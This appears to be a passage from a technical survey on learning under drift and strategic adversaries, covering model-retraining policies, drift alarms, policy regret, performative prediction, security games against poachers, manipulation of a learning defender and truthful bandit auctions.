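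When demand is censored, the manager keeps a list of stock levels that could still be best and always orders the largest. Whatever the demand, her sales let her work out how every smaller level on the list would have done. She removes a level once the data clearly show that it is too high, so her orders never rise between restarts. She compares demand distributions only up to her current order. If they differ too much, or if no level remains on the list, she restarts from the highest level.

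She can't see a change that affects only how far demand exceeds her current order, but if that order is at or above the best level, such a change doesn't alter the best level. For example, if an unmet request costs three times as much as an unsold item, the best order is just large enough to meet demand on 75% of days, no matter how far demand exceeds it on the other days. Censoring therefore doesn't worsen the growth rate of her dynamic regret, which is about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the demand distribution. The two-target game has no such safeguard, because extra coverage of target 1 hides a fall in a.

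The regret guarantee requires a very high alarm threshold. In a game of 10,000 days, the manager would need about 125 days to detect a change that left no overlap between old and new demand, even with full demand data, a 95% confidence level and 5,000 stable days before the change. If the share of days with demand below some level changed by 50 percentage points, she would need about 1,000 days. In a game of 1,000 days, the threshold is so high that no change could trigger the alarm. A real shop would therefore have to use a lower threshold and give up the guarantee.

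### When an update is worth its cost

Even strong evidence of a change doesn't settle whether the player should update. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a rule that weighs the cost of updating against the cost of staleness, the loss from keeping an outdated model:

Update if P(change) > cost of updating / cost of staleness

The rule follows from comparing expected costs. An update costs the same whether or not anything has changed, while keeping the old model loses money only if something has. In Katz's example, an update costs $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, so the update pays for itself if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the next scheduled review is ten days away, a stale model would lose $5,000 by then, so the manager should update once she thinks a change is more than 20% likely.

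The evidence needed to reach 20% depends on how likely a change seemed beforehand. Katz recommends a higher starting probability around known events, such as a price change. In the CUSUM example, a defender who starts at 10% reaches 20% once her results are 2.25 times as probable under the higher attack rate as under the original one. If she starts at 0.1%, she needs a ratio of about 250. Both ratios are far below the 10,000 that corresponds to the threshold of 9.21, which was set without considering what updates or attacks cost her.

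Katz doesn't test the rule. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting a day for better evidence, and it relies on the update working. After a change, a player may have too little new data to learn a good strategy, so an immediate update could replace an outdated strategy with an inaccurate one.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that adds a model's errors over a fixed horizon to a penalty for each retraining. A simple regression forecasts the errors of the current model and of models the user could train later. At each step, the user compares the 95th percentile of the forecast total, a pessimistic estimate, for retraining now and for keeping the current model, and chooses the option with the lower value. The method needs past models and data to learn how performance decays.

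### Alarms and calendars in retraining studies

Several recent studies compare retraining prediction models when a drift alarm goes off with retraining them on a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 experiments on artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each artificial stream contained 10,000 examples, with drift starting halfway through. The model could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and in the main experiments each new version took effect after 11, 105 or 520 steps.

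Dasari compared retraining on a schedule with retraining triggered by an alarm, and tested two kinds of alarm. One went off when the recent error rate passed a fixed threshold. The other used ADWIN, which tests for a difference in average error between older and newer parts of a variable-length window. The table shows average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

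| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a calendar schedule clearly outperformed both alarms, ADWIN and the error threshold, under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, when the data alternated between two patterns every 1,000 steps, both alarms outperformed the calendar schedule, but the error threshold's lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On network traffic with abrupt drift, the calendar schedule reached 88.4% and ADWIN 61.8%, though Dasari had only three versions of that stream.

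The error-threshold alarm used up most of its retrainings on false alarms before the drift began. With the shortest delay, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before an abrupt change and none afterwards. A longer delay helped because no new retraining could start while another was in progress. Accuracy after the change rose from 49.3% with the 11-step delay to 71.7% with the 520-step delay. ADWIN triggered too few retrainings under gradual drift, only 30% of those it was allowed.

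Updating on a calendar did better partly because the alarm's threshold was poorly chosen. The normal error rate was about 23.8%, and the alarm sounded when the rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. If errors are independent, the rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it would exceed 27% by chance about 15% of the time. A defender with a better-calibrated test could expect fewer wasted updates, although Dasari's results show how much harm a badly chosen threshold can do.

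When the model also updated after every example, the choice of retraining policy made almost no difference to accuracy. Average accuracy on the artificial data was between 77.1% and 77.4% under all four policies, including never retraining. Dasari used a simple linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, so slower feedback could change this result.

Regol and colleagues found more support for alarms. On five real and two artificial datasets, they averaged total cost over a range of retraining costs. Retraining on an ADWIN alarm cost less than retraining on a fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets, while alarms based on two other tests did so on only two. The scoring rules help explain the difference from Dasari's results. Regol and colleagues included the cost of each retraining, so an alarm that rarely sounded lowered the total, whereas Dasari allowed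 a fixed number of retrainings and measured only accuracy, so leaving some unused brought no benefit.

Alarms still performed poorly when retraining was expensive. In a dataset of electricity prices, Regol and colleagues set the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period at 1. When each retraining cost 0.9, the total cost was 3.27 with the ADWIN alarm and 3.34 with the calendar, but only 2.78 with no retraining. When each retraining cost 0.1, the totals were 2.47 with the alarm and 2.54 with the calendar. The forecasting method had a lower total in both cases, 2.69 and 2.24 respectively, because it could take the cost of retraining into account.

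Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to test yearly decisions about whether to update a model. They measured how often the model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Without updates, this figure averaged 60.8% from 2010 to 2018. Retraining every year raised it to 66.1%, at a cost of 45 units. A policy that responded to drift retrained the model once and made two cheaper adjustments to the predicted probabilities. It reached 64.1% for 12 units, which is about 60% of the improvement for about a quarter of the cost. But they chose the policy's alarm thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, so a lender who had to choose thresholds in advance might do worse.

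Most of the drift in these studies comes from changing markets, lending rules and artificial shifts, which don't respond to the retraining policy. Even the network attacks in Dasari's study came from recorded traffic, so the intruders couldn't react to the model. An attacker who knows the defender's alarm rule could delay detection by keeping his changes small, for example by raising his success rate to only 12% when her test is designed to detect a rate of 20%. If she updates on a known schedule instead, he could change his methods just after each update.

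## Adversaries that respond to the deployed strategy

Deployment itself can cause drift, because new patrols change what poachers do. Unlike seasonal drift, this kind may stop once the defender stops changing her strategy, which gives her a reason to keep it fixed.

### What a short trial misses

Suppose the attacker in the two-target game values both targets equally (a = 1) but reacts to last month's coverage instead of this month's. The defender has been covering target 1 with probability 0.6, so he strikes target 2 and she loses 0.6 a month. She tries 0.4 for one month. He is still reacting to 0.6, so he strikes target 2 again and she loses only 0.4. If she then adopts 0.4, he switches to target 1 the next month and she loses 6 a month from then on, which she would have seen in a two-month trial.

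Ordinary regret is misleading in the same way. If she covers target 1 with probability 0.6 for 100 months, her ordinary regret is 60, because covering target 2 all the time would have stopped every attack he actually made. Her policy regret, which accounts for how he would have reacted, is only about 10, because covering target 1 with probability 0.5, the best fixed strategy, would have saved her 0.1 a month.

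An adversary can also exploit a player's learning algorithm. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the player uses Exp3, and the adversary runs a copy of it on her past choices and losses. He then sets each option's next loss equal to the probability that Exp3 will pick it. Any option she favours therefore has a high loss, so she ends up choosing about evenly, and with two options she loses about 1/2 per round. If she had stuck to one option, the copy would have kept lowering that option's probability, and her losses would have shrunk.

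### Memory and the length of a block

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the adversary's memory is unlimited. Suppose the player has two options. One of them must have a probability of at least 1/2 of being her first choice. An adversary who knows her algorithm can make every later loss 1 if she starts with that option and 0 if she starts with the other. She can't learn to avoid this, because she makes her first choice before she has any data. Over a million rounds, she loses at least about 500,000 on average, while playing the other option throughout would have brought no loss. Her ordinary regret is still zero, because both options bring the same loss in every round.

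The player can do much better if the adversary remembers only the last m rounds. She can divide the game into blocks of b rounds, where b is larger than m, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the blocks. The algorithm picks an option at the start of each block, and she plays that option until the block ends. She then gives the algorithm the average loss over the block, as if the block had been a single round.

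For the first m rounds of a block, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous option. After that, his response has settled, and the remaining b − m rounds show her how he would behave if she had always played the current one. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, her policy regret is at most

b × R(T/b) + mT/b + b

The first term is the original algorithm's regret, scaled up because each of its rounds now lasts b rounds. The second accounts for the first m rounds of every block, when losses can be misleading, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks make the adversary's settled response clearer but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

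With Exp3 and the block length that Arora and colleagues choose, policy regret grows as T^(2/3). For two options and a million rounds, the learner holds each choice for about 47 rounds, and the bound on her policy regret is about 21,300 × (m + 1), where m is the number of past rounds the adversary remembers. That is 0.043 a round for m = 1 and 0.23 for m = 10. She can use the method without knowing m, but knowing it lets her choose a better block length. For m = 10, the bound is smallest with blocks of about 345 rounds, where it falls to 0.087 a round.

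The method can also handle some drift that her play doesn't cause. Arora and colleagues extend it to a benchmark that may switch options a limited number of times. The bound still grows as T^(2/3), but it is far weaker. With two options, ten switches and an adversary who remembers one round, the bound over a million rounds is about 0.25 a round, and she can hold each choice for only about eight rounds.

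### Retraining when the target moves in response

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, and the paper examines when repeated retraining converges.

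In one of their examples, the player chooses a number x, the adversary moves to 1 + εx, and she loses the squared distance between the two. The constant ε measures how strongly he responds to her choice. Each time she retrains, she moves to the position where she last observed him. Suppose she starts at 0, finds him at 1 and then deploys x = 1. The table shows her first four deployed strategies for different values of ε.

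| Response (ε) | Deployed strategies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | They approach 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | They approach 2/3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | They rise without limit |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | They alternate forever |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | They rise ever faster |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | They swing ever more widely |

Unless ε = 1, the adversary's response matches her strategy at x = 1/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies her distance from this point by |ε|, so she approaches it only if |ε| < 1.

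With ε = 0.5, a player who learns once and keeps x = 1 faces an adversary at 1.5 and loses 0.25 in every round. Her data were exact, so all of her loss comes from his response to the strategy she deployed. Each retraining cuts the loss per round to a quarter of its previous value. After nine retrainings, he is less than 0.001 away from her strategy, and she can stop retraining.

If the adversary also drifts for other reasons, his response can make the drift harder to follow. Suppose his position rises by v between retrainings even when x stays the same. The gap after each retraining is then v plus ε times the previous gap, so it settles at v/(1 − ε), which is 2v when ε = 0.5 and 10v when ε = 0.9.

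A fixed strategy can succeed where retraining fails. With ε = −1.2, retraining moves the player further and further from the adversary, but if she kept playing x = 5/11, he would move to 5/11 too and she would lose nothing. She can find this strategy from two observations if his response is linear. He moves to 1 when she plays 0 and to −0.2 when she plays 1, so his response to x is 1 − 1.2x, which equals x at 5/11. Learn-then-deploy therefore works here if she uses the learning phase to find out how he responds to different strategies, rather than only where he is at the moment.

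### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the condition on ε. The data now come from a probability distribution that depends on the deployed strategy. They measure the change in that distribution by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into another. If a change in strategy moves the distribution by at most ε times the size of the change, retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

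ε < γ/β

Here γ is the minimum curvature of the player's loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the strategy or the data change. Strong curvature keeps each retrained strategy close to the previous one, even though the data have changed. For squared distance, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the table. When she retrains on samples instead of the whole distribution, the guarantee requires large enough samples and an ε below half the general limit.

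The theorem assumes that the same strategy always produces the same data. This excludes drift that is independent of the strategy, as well as an adversary who is still reacting to an earlier strategy when the defender collects data. For the theorem to apply, a defender facing a slow attacker would have to wait for the attacker's response to settle before each retraining.

The two-target game violates the condition in two ways. For given attack frequencies, the defender's loss is linear in her coverage, so γ is zero, and the attacker's response jumps at a coverage of 0.5. Suppose she covers target 1 half the time, sees attacks only on target 2, and retrains as if those attacks would continue. She moves all her coverage to target 2. The attacker then switches to target 1, so at the next retraining she moves all her coverage there, and he switches back. Her loss alternates between 10 and 1,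 averaging 5.5, whereas it would have been 0.5 if she had left her coverage at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although 1/2 is the best choice.

They also used records of 18,357 people to simulate a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The simulated borrowers could adjust three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few steps when the borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Only the setting with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The records were real, but a formula generated the borrowers' responses, so the experiment can't show which setting is realistic.

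### A stable strategy may not be the best one

At a stable point, the player has no reason to change her strategy given the data it produces. Another strategy might still be better, because it would produce different data. In the model with 1 + εx, the stable point is also optimal, since she loses nothing there. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

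The same numbers can describe a bank that lends to two groups of borrowers. The bank predicts a default rate of 0.5 + x for the riskier group and 0.5 − x for the safer one, and its predictions affect the interest rates it charges. The riskier group's actual default rate is 0.7 + 0.2x, and the safer group's is 0.3 − 0.2x. The bank wants to minimise its squared prediction error.

Retraining leads to x = 0.25. The bank then predicts that 75% of the riskier group will default, and 75% do. Its average squared error is 0.1875, all of it from not knowing which individuals will default. At x = 1/3, the bank predicts that 83% will default and only 77% do, but its error is slightly lower, at 0.183. The higher x pushes the groups' default rates further apart, partly by causing more defaults in the riskier group. This makes individual outcomes easier to predict, which more than makes up for the inaccurate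 forecast of the rates.

The bank would never find x = 1/3 by retraining, because the data collected at that point would always make a smaller x look better. To find it, the bank has to compare the total results of different strategies after borrowers have responded to each. A leader in a Stackelberg game makes the same comparison when choosing a commitment. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal points are close together when responses are weak and the loss is strongly curved, so in that case retraining leads to a nearly optimal strategy.

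### Who leads when both sides update

These models assume that the adversary responds fully before the player updates again. If the player updates much faster than the adversary, the adversary becomes the leader and the player becomes the follower. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter that retrains every few hours while spammers redesign their emails once a week. A spammer gains more from an email that will do best after the filter has adapted to it than from one that only passes today's filter, because the filter will change long before the week is over.

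In general, the slower side leads, because the faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's moves. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the gap in speed is large enough, both sides' average results approach those of the Stackelberg game in which the slower side moves first. The player can therefore choose her role by choosing how often to update, if she can tell how quickly the other side adapts.

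Zrnic and colleagues find cases in which both sides do better when the player lets the adversary lead. In one case, a bank predicts an outcome by multiplying each applicant's score by a weight, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 units. The numbers below assume that scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that they would predict the outcome perfectly without inflation.

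| Who leads | Inflation of scores | Bank's weight on the score | Bank's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the bank leads, applicants take its weight as given and inflate their scores as much as they can. The bank anticipates this and puts little weight on the score. When the applicants lead, they know that more inflation will make the bank reduce the weight, so they stop at 1. This advantage depends on the bank's formula having no constant term. All applicants inflate their scores by the same amount, so a bank that could add a constant to its predictions would cancel the inflation.

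The defender in the two-target game prefers to lead. Suppose she re-optimises her coverage every week, while the attacker settles on a plan for a whole year. He can attack target 1 slightly more than one time in eleven and target 2 otherwise. Her best response is then to cover target 1 all the time, and she loses about 10/11, or 0.91, from attacks on target 2. If she covered target 2 instead, she would lose about as much from the rare attacks on target 1. If she held her coverage at 0.5 until he adapted to it, she would lose only 0.5. Updating quickly nearly doubles her loss, even though every update is the best response to accurate data.

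A slow player still has to find the best strategy to hold. Zrnic and colleagues use a method similar to the pricing algorithm of Yang and colleagues, but the player lets the other side adapt for a period before measuring the effect of each small change. If her loss after adaptation is a convex function of her strategy, her regret over T such periods grows at most as T^(3/4). A constant period length can be enough, even as the game gets longer, when the other side improves its response steadily and starts each period from where it left off. If it started from an arbitrary point each time, the extra regret could grow in proportion to T.

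### Poachers who react late

A standard Stackelberg game assumes that attackers know the defender's strategy before they act. In *When Security Games Go Green*, Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) argue that this assumption doesn't suit poaching and illegal fishing. One reason, according to De Nittis and Trovò's survey, is that frequent attackers spend little time and effort watching patrols before each attack. Fang and colleagues propose green security games, in which poachers react to a mixture of recent patrols.

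A defender who knows how late the poachers react can use the delay. Suppose that in the two-target game she alternates between covering only target 1 and only target 2. The table compares this with a constant coverage of 0.5, again with a = 1 and ties broken in her favour.

| What the attacker reacts to | Average loss when alternating | Average loss at constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's coverage | 0 | 0.5 |
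| An equal mixture of last month's and this month's | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| This month's coverage | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If the attacker reacts only to last month's coverage, a defender who alternates between targets always covers the one he strikes, because it is the one she left uncovered last month. A planned sequence of strategies can therefore outperform every constant strategy, and she can compute it in advance without updating it. But she has to estimate his delay accurately. If he reacts sooner than she expects, she loses eleven times as much by alternating as she would with constant coverage.

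Poachers may also react to their own results. Kar, Fang and colleagues propose a model of this behaviour, SHARP, in *A Game of Thrones*. It builds on two patterns that De Nittis and Trovò describe: attackers who succeed at a target tend to choose similar targets in the next round, and attackers who fail tend to avoid similar targets. Similarity is based on features such as patrol coverage, animal density and distance from the poacher's starting point.

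For each kind of target, SHARP scores a round as the number of successful attacks minus the number of failed ones, divided by the total. Eight successes and two failures give a score of 0.6. If the next round has three successes and seven failures, its score is −0.4, and the average over the two rounds is 0.1. When the average is high, the modelled attacker gives more weight to the animals at such targets and less to the patrols and the distance. If a kind of target doesn't appear in a round, the defender estimates its score from the most similar kinds that do.

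An earlier model, when fitted to data from human participants, implied that heavy patrols attracted attackers, even though the participants had mostly chosen targets with moderate or very low coverage. SHARP also corrects this result, by assuming that attackers underestimate low and medium probabilities of meeting a patrol and overestimate high ones. With one possible setting of the formula, they would treat a 20% chance as about 6% and an 80% chance as about 94%. A defender who ignored this might spread her patrols thinly over many targets and deter almost no attackers.

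Kar and colleagues compared SHARP with other models in repeated games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each experiment lasted several weeks and had its own group of participants, so the researchers could watch people adapt to a series of defender strategies. They report that SHARP had advantages over the other models, and they later tested it against wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia. Neither the online participants nor the experts faced a poacher's risks, such as arrest or losing a season's income, so real poachers might react more strongly to failure.

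If SHARP is right, a defender may need a long time to see how poachers ultimately respond to a new strategy. The model averages results over all past rounds, so no single round has a lasting effect like that of the first choice in the proof by Arora and colleagues, but old results lose influence slowly. After two years of monthly rounds, six months under a new patrol schedule would make up only a fifth of the average, so poachers would still choose targets largely based on what had worked under the old schedule.

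## Adversaries that manipulate the learner

A poacher who reacts to last month's patrols still chooses the target that seems best to him in each round, so his choices reveal something about his real preferences. A strategic attacker may instead choose a target to mislead the defender. This is a reason not to separate learning from deployment, because an attacker who knows when learning ends only has to mislead the defender until then. But a defender who never stops updating always gives him a reason to mislead her, so separation also has an advantage.

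### Lying until the learning phase ends

Suppose the defender in the two-target game again searches for the boundary with ten halving tests and then commits permanently. If a = 1 and the attacker responds honestly, he gains about 5.5 over the ten tests. She then commits to a coverage of 0.5, which gives him 0.5 a round.

Suppose he instead strikes target 2 in every test, pretending to have no interest in target 1. She keeps halving her coverage of target 1 and increasing her coverage of target 2, so he gains only about 1 over the ten tests. She then commits to covering target 1 with probability 0.001. He switches to target 1 and gains almost 1 a round, while she loses almost 10 a round. Within ten rounds of deployment, he recovers what he gave up by deceiving her in the tests. She notices the deception at once but can't respond because she has stopped updating.

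If the defender would react to such a switch, the attacker has to keep pretending after she has finished learning. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, study an attacker who picks a false set of payoffs and behaves consistently with them, both while she learns and afterwards, so she can't distinguish him from an attacker who really has those payoffs. They leave out what each side gains or loses during learning, because they expect deployment to last much longer.

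They prove that the attacker can never do better than to make the learner play her maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the two-target game, that strategy covers target 1 with probability 10/11, and she loses 0.91 wherever he strikes. He can induce it by imitating an attacker with a = 10, whose interests are exactly opposed to hers. He then strikes target 2 and gains 0.91 a round instead of 0.5. He loses nothing by lying even during the ten tests, where he gains about 5.7, because the search moves towards heavier coverage of target 1.

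Their result follows from the defender's maximin payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself. She never adopts a strategy that she expects to give her less, so the target she expects the attacker to strike must have enough coverage to give her at least that payoff. The attacker prefers less coverage, so he can't do better than strike his favourite target when it has exactly that much. He gets this outcome by imitating an attacker whose interests are opposed to hers. The defender has then learned nothing useful, since she could have computed the maximin strategy from her own payoffs before the first test.

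### Committing to a rule for using the answers

The attacker's trick works because the defender always plays the strategy that looks best given what she has learned. Gan and colleagues propose that she instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a strategy to each type of attacker she might identify. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

Suppose a can be 1, 3 or 10. If the defender identifies a as 10, she covers target 1 with probability slightly less than 10/11. An attacker who really has a = 10 then prefers target 1, and she loses barely more than 0.91. An impostor with a = 1 has to strike target 1 too, which gives him only about 0.09. If she identifies a as 1 or 3, she covers target 1 with probability 0.75. She can't cover it less for a = 1 alone, because that attacker would then claim to have a = 3.

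| True value of a | Her loss if he were honest | Her loss if she plays the learned optimum and he lies | Her loss under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Gan and colleagues score a defender's policy by dividing her payoff by what she would have earned from an honest attacker, and taking the lowest such ratio over all attacker types. For security games with a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the policy with the highest score. No type gains by lying under the policy it produces.

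They also propose a simpler method for when the list is infinite or unknown. At the optimum the defender learns, several targets are usually tied as the best choice for the type the attacker claims to be. An honest attacker doesn't care which of them he strikes, but an impostor does. The defender therefore chooses at random which tied target to steer him towards, favouring those where an attack hurts her less.

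In Gan and colleagues' experiments on randomly generated games, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation when the attacker types were also random. She lost much more when they added a type whose interests were exactly opposed to hers. The best policy sometimes brought her close to the payoff she would have received from honest attackers, and the simpler method usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy. Deception is therefore most dangerous to a defender when the attacker could plausibly just want to harm her.

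The ratio can make the harm look small because it depends on where the payoff scale starts. Gan and colleagues shift all payoffs so that none is negative. If the worst payoff in the two-target game counts as 0 and the best as 10, deception by an attacker with a = 1 gives a ratio of 0.96, even though it raises the defender's loss by 82%.

### Delaying the updates

The defender can also make lying unprofitable by waiting before she uses each observation. Haghtalab and colleagues analyse this for an attacker who discounts the future, valuing a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now. He might discount it because he could be caught or leave the area.

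If she uses an observation only after D rounds, a lie can't benefit him before then. Even if it brought him the maximum payoff of 1 in every later round, its value to him today would be at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, or a twentieth of one round's maximum payoff. With a delay of one round, it is 9. An attacker facing the 50-round delay will never give up more than about 0.05 in one round to mislead her.

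When a = 1 in the two-target game, the adversary's expected gains from the two targets differ by |1 − 2p|. He therefore has a reason to lie only if the learner's coverage is within about 0.026 of the boundary. If she finds the apparent boundary and adds 0.026 to it, she loses at most about 0.05 more per round than she would with the best coverage.

The defender has to wait much longer if the attacker is patient. With γ = 0.99, she needs a delay of about 756 rounds to get the same limit, and no delay deters an attacker who doesn't discount at all. If she changes patrols monthly, even a 50-round delay lasts more than four years. If the attacker's payoffs also drift by 0.0001 a round, a 50-round delay adds at most 0.01 to her loss per round under the earlier smooth bound with L = 1.

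The simplest way to impose the delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy acts once every D rounds, but this can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the regret by using batches. For example, the defender could plan each 50-round batch using only data from before the previous batch began. In security games with a fixed number of targets, the researchers obtain regret that grows as log T plus a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm tolerates false responses near the boundaries. If the defender doesn't know γ, she can run several versions of the algorithm with increasingly long delays, but her guarantee is weaker.

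Batches separate learning from deployment for short periods while learning continues. A defender who wants to learn only once can use the same idea by fixing her tests in advance and waiting 50 rounds between the last test and the final commitment. If she plays the maximin strategy while she waits, she loses about 20 in the two-target game. She must also not use the data early. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party who withholds the data from her.

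### Auctions that have to explore first

In some auctions, the auctioneer can't guarantee honest bids without separating the phases. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies an auctioneer who sells one advertising space on a website. Each advertiser privately knows what a click is worth to her and submits a single bid before the first round. In each round the auctioneer shows one advertisement and sees whether a visitor clicks on it, and he charges the advertisers after the last round. He doesn't know the click rates in advance, so he faces a bandit problem in which the advertisers may lie about their values.

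A mechanism is a rule for choosing advertisements and charging for them. It is truthful if honest bidding is always best for each advertiser. Babaioff and colleagues use a strict version of this condition, in which no advertiser regrets an honest bid, whatever the visitors do.

To set a truthful price, the auctioneer has to know how many clicks an advertiser would have received with a lower bid. Suppose advertiser A bids $2 a click and advertiser B bids $1. The auctioneer shows the higher bidder first. If a visitor clicks, that advertiser keeps the space. Otherwise, the two take turns. A's advertisement gets a click in the first round, so she keeps the space and receives 50 clicks in total.

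If A had bid less than $1, B would have gone first. If B's advertisement had then received no click, the two would have taken turns and A would have received, say, 25 of her 50 clicks, but if it had received a click, A would have received none. Under the standard formula for truthful prices, A should pay $25 in the first case and $50 in the second. The auctioneer can't tell which price is right because he didn't show B's advertisement in the first round.

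Babaioff and colleagues prove that a deterministic truthful mechanism for two advertisers must avoid this problem by separating exploration from exploitation. If a click in some round can affect later choices, the bids must not affect which advertisement appears in that round. Besides a mild technical condition, the theorem assumes that an advertiser who places no value on clicks pays nothing and that the choice of advertisement doesn't depend on the currency of the bids. With more than two advertisers, they prove a weaker kind of separation. To prove the full version, they also assume that a change in one advertiser's bid never moves a round from a second advertiser to a third.

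The auctioneer can satisfy the condition by showing every advertisement equally often at no charge and estimating the click rates. He then gives the remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest product of bid and estimated click rate. For each click, he charges her the lowest bid that would still have won. This is explore-then-commit with the length of the exploration phase fixed in advance.

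Separating learning from deployment increases the auctioneer's regret, which Babaioff and colleagues measure as the total value lost compared with always showing the best advertisement. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret of a separated mechanism is at least of order T^(2/3), whereas ordinary bandit algorithms achieve about √T. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. If one advertisement is clearly best, ordinary algorithms can reduce their regret to order log T, but the regret of a separated mechanism with a T^(2/3) guarantee still grows almost as fast as T^(2/3). In 2009, Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade found the same T^(2/3) rate for the auctioneer's loss of revenue.

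Honest bidding remains best even if the click rates change over time, because the strict condition covers every possible pattern of clicks. The auctioneer's estimates can still go out of date. To correct them, he has to schedule more exploration that ignores the bids.

A randomised mechanism can avoid the T^(2/3) regret, as Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Slivkins showed in 2010. With a small probability, the auctioneer replaces an advertiser's bid with a random lower one and runs the auction on that. He then pays her a rebate based on the clicks the lower bid brings, scaled up because he rarely does this. Her payment is correct on average, and regret falls to about √T. However, honest bidding is now best only on average over the auctioneer's random choices, so an unlucky advertiser may find afterwards that a different bid would have served her better.

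These results depend on charging the participants. A park authority can't charge poachers for the targets they choose, so the theorem doesn't show that a defender must separate learning from deployment.

### Opponents who can predict the updates

A player who keeps learning can lose to an opponent who knows how she learns. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner uses a Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL) method, which favours the actions with the best total payoff so far, while a penalty term keeps her from changing too abruptly. A step size η sets how strongly she reacts. The opponent knows the game and her update rule.

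In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 if the choices match, and the learner wins 1 if they differ. Suppose she chooses each side with probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff so far), and the opponent alternates between heads and tails. After he plays heads, she is slightly more likely to choose tails. He plays tails next and gains about η on average. Her totals for the two sides are then equal, so he gains nothing on average when he next plays heads.

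He therefore gains about η/2 per round, which over a million rounds is about 500 if η = 0.001 and 50,000 if η = 0.1. If she instead tossed a fair coin in every round and never learned, she would lose nothing on average.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in most large random zero-sum games, an opponent who alternates between two suitable strategies gains an amount proportional to ηT. With ten actions on each side, however, their lower bound on this gain is less than a trillionth of ηT. The actual gain can be far larger, as in matching pennies, but the theorem doesn't establish how large it usually is.

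A learner with a small step size η can lose substantial payoff to an opponent who never changes his strategy. She needs on the order of 1/η rounds to abandon an inferior action, and loses payoff until she does. With two actions and exponential weights, she loses about 0.69/η in total, which is about 693 for η = 0.001 and 7 for η = 0.1. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this loss grows with the number of inferior actions.

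In a zero-sum game, the opponent's gain above his guaranteed value is at most the learner's regret. If the learner sets η near 1/√T, both kinds of loss grow as √T, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. A learner who wants to follow drift can't make η that small. If she keeps it at 0.1, the alternating opponent in matching pennies takes about 0.05 from her every round.

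Low regret protects the learner less in other games. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) describes earlier work on opponents who know her payoffs. If her regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, such an opponent can usually earn nearly as much per round as he would by leading a Stackelberg game against her. He does this by choosing which strategies she learns to respond to.

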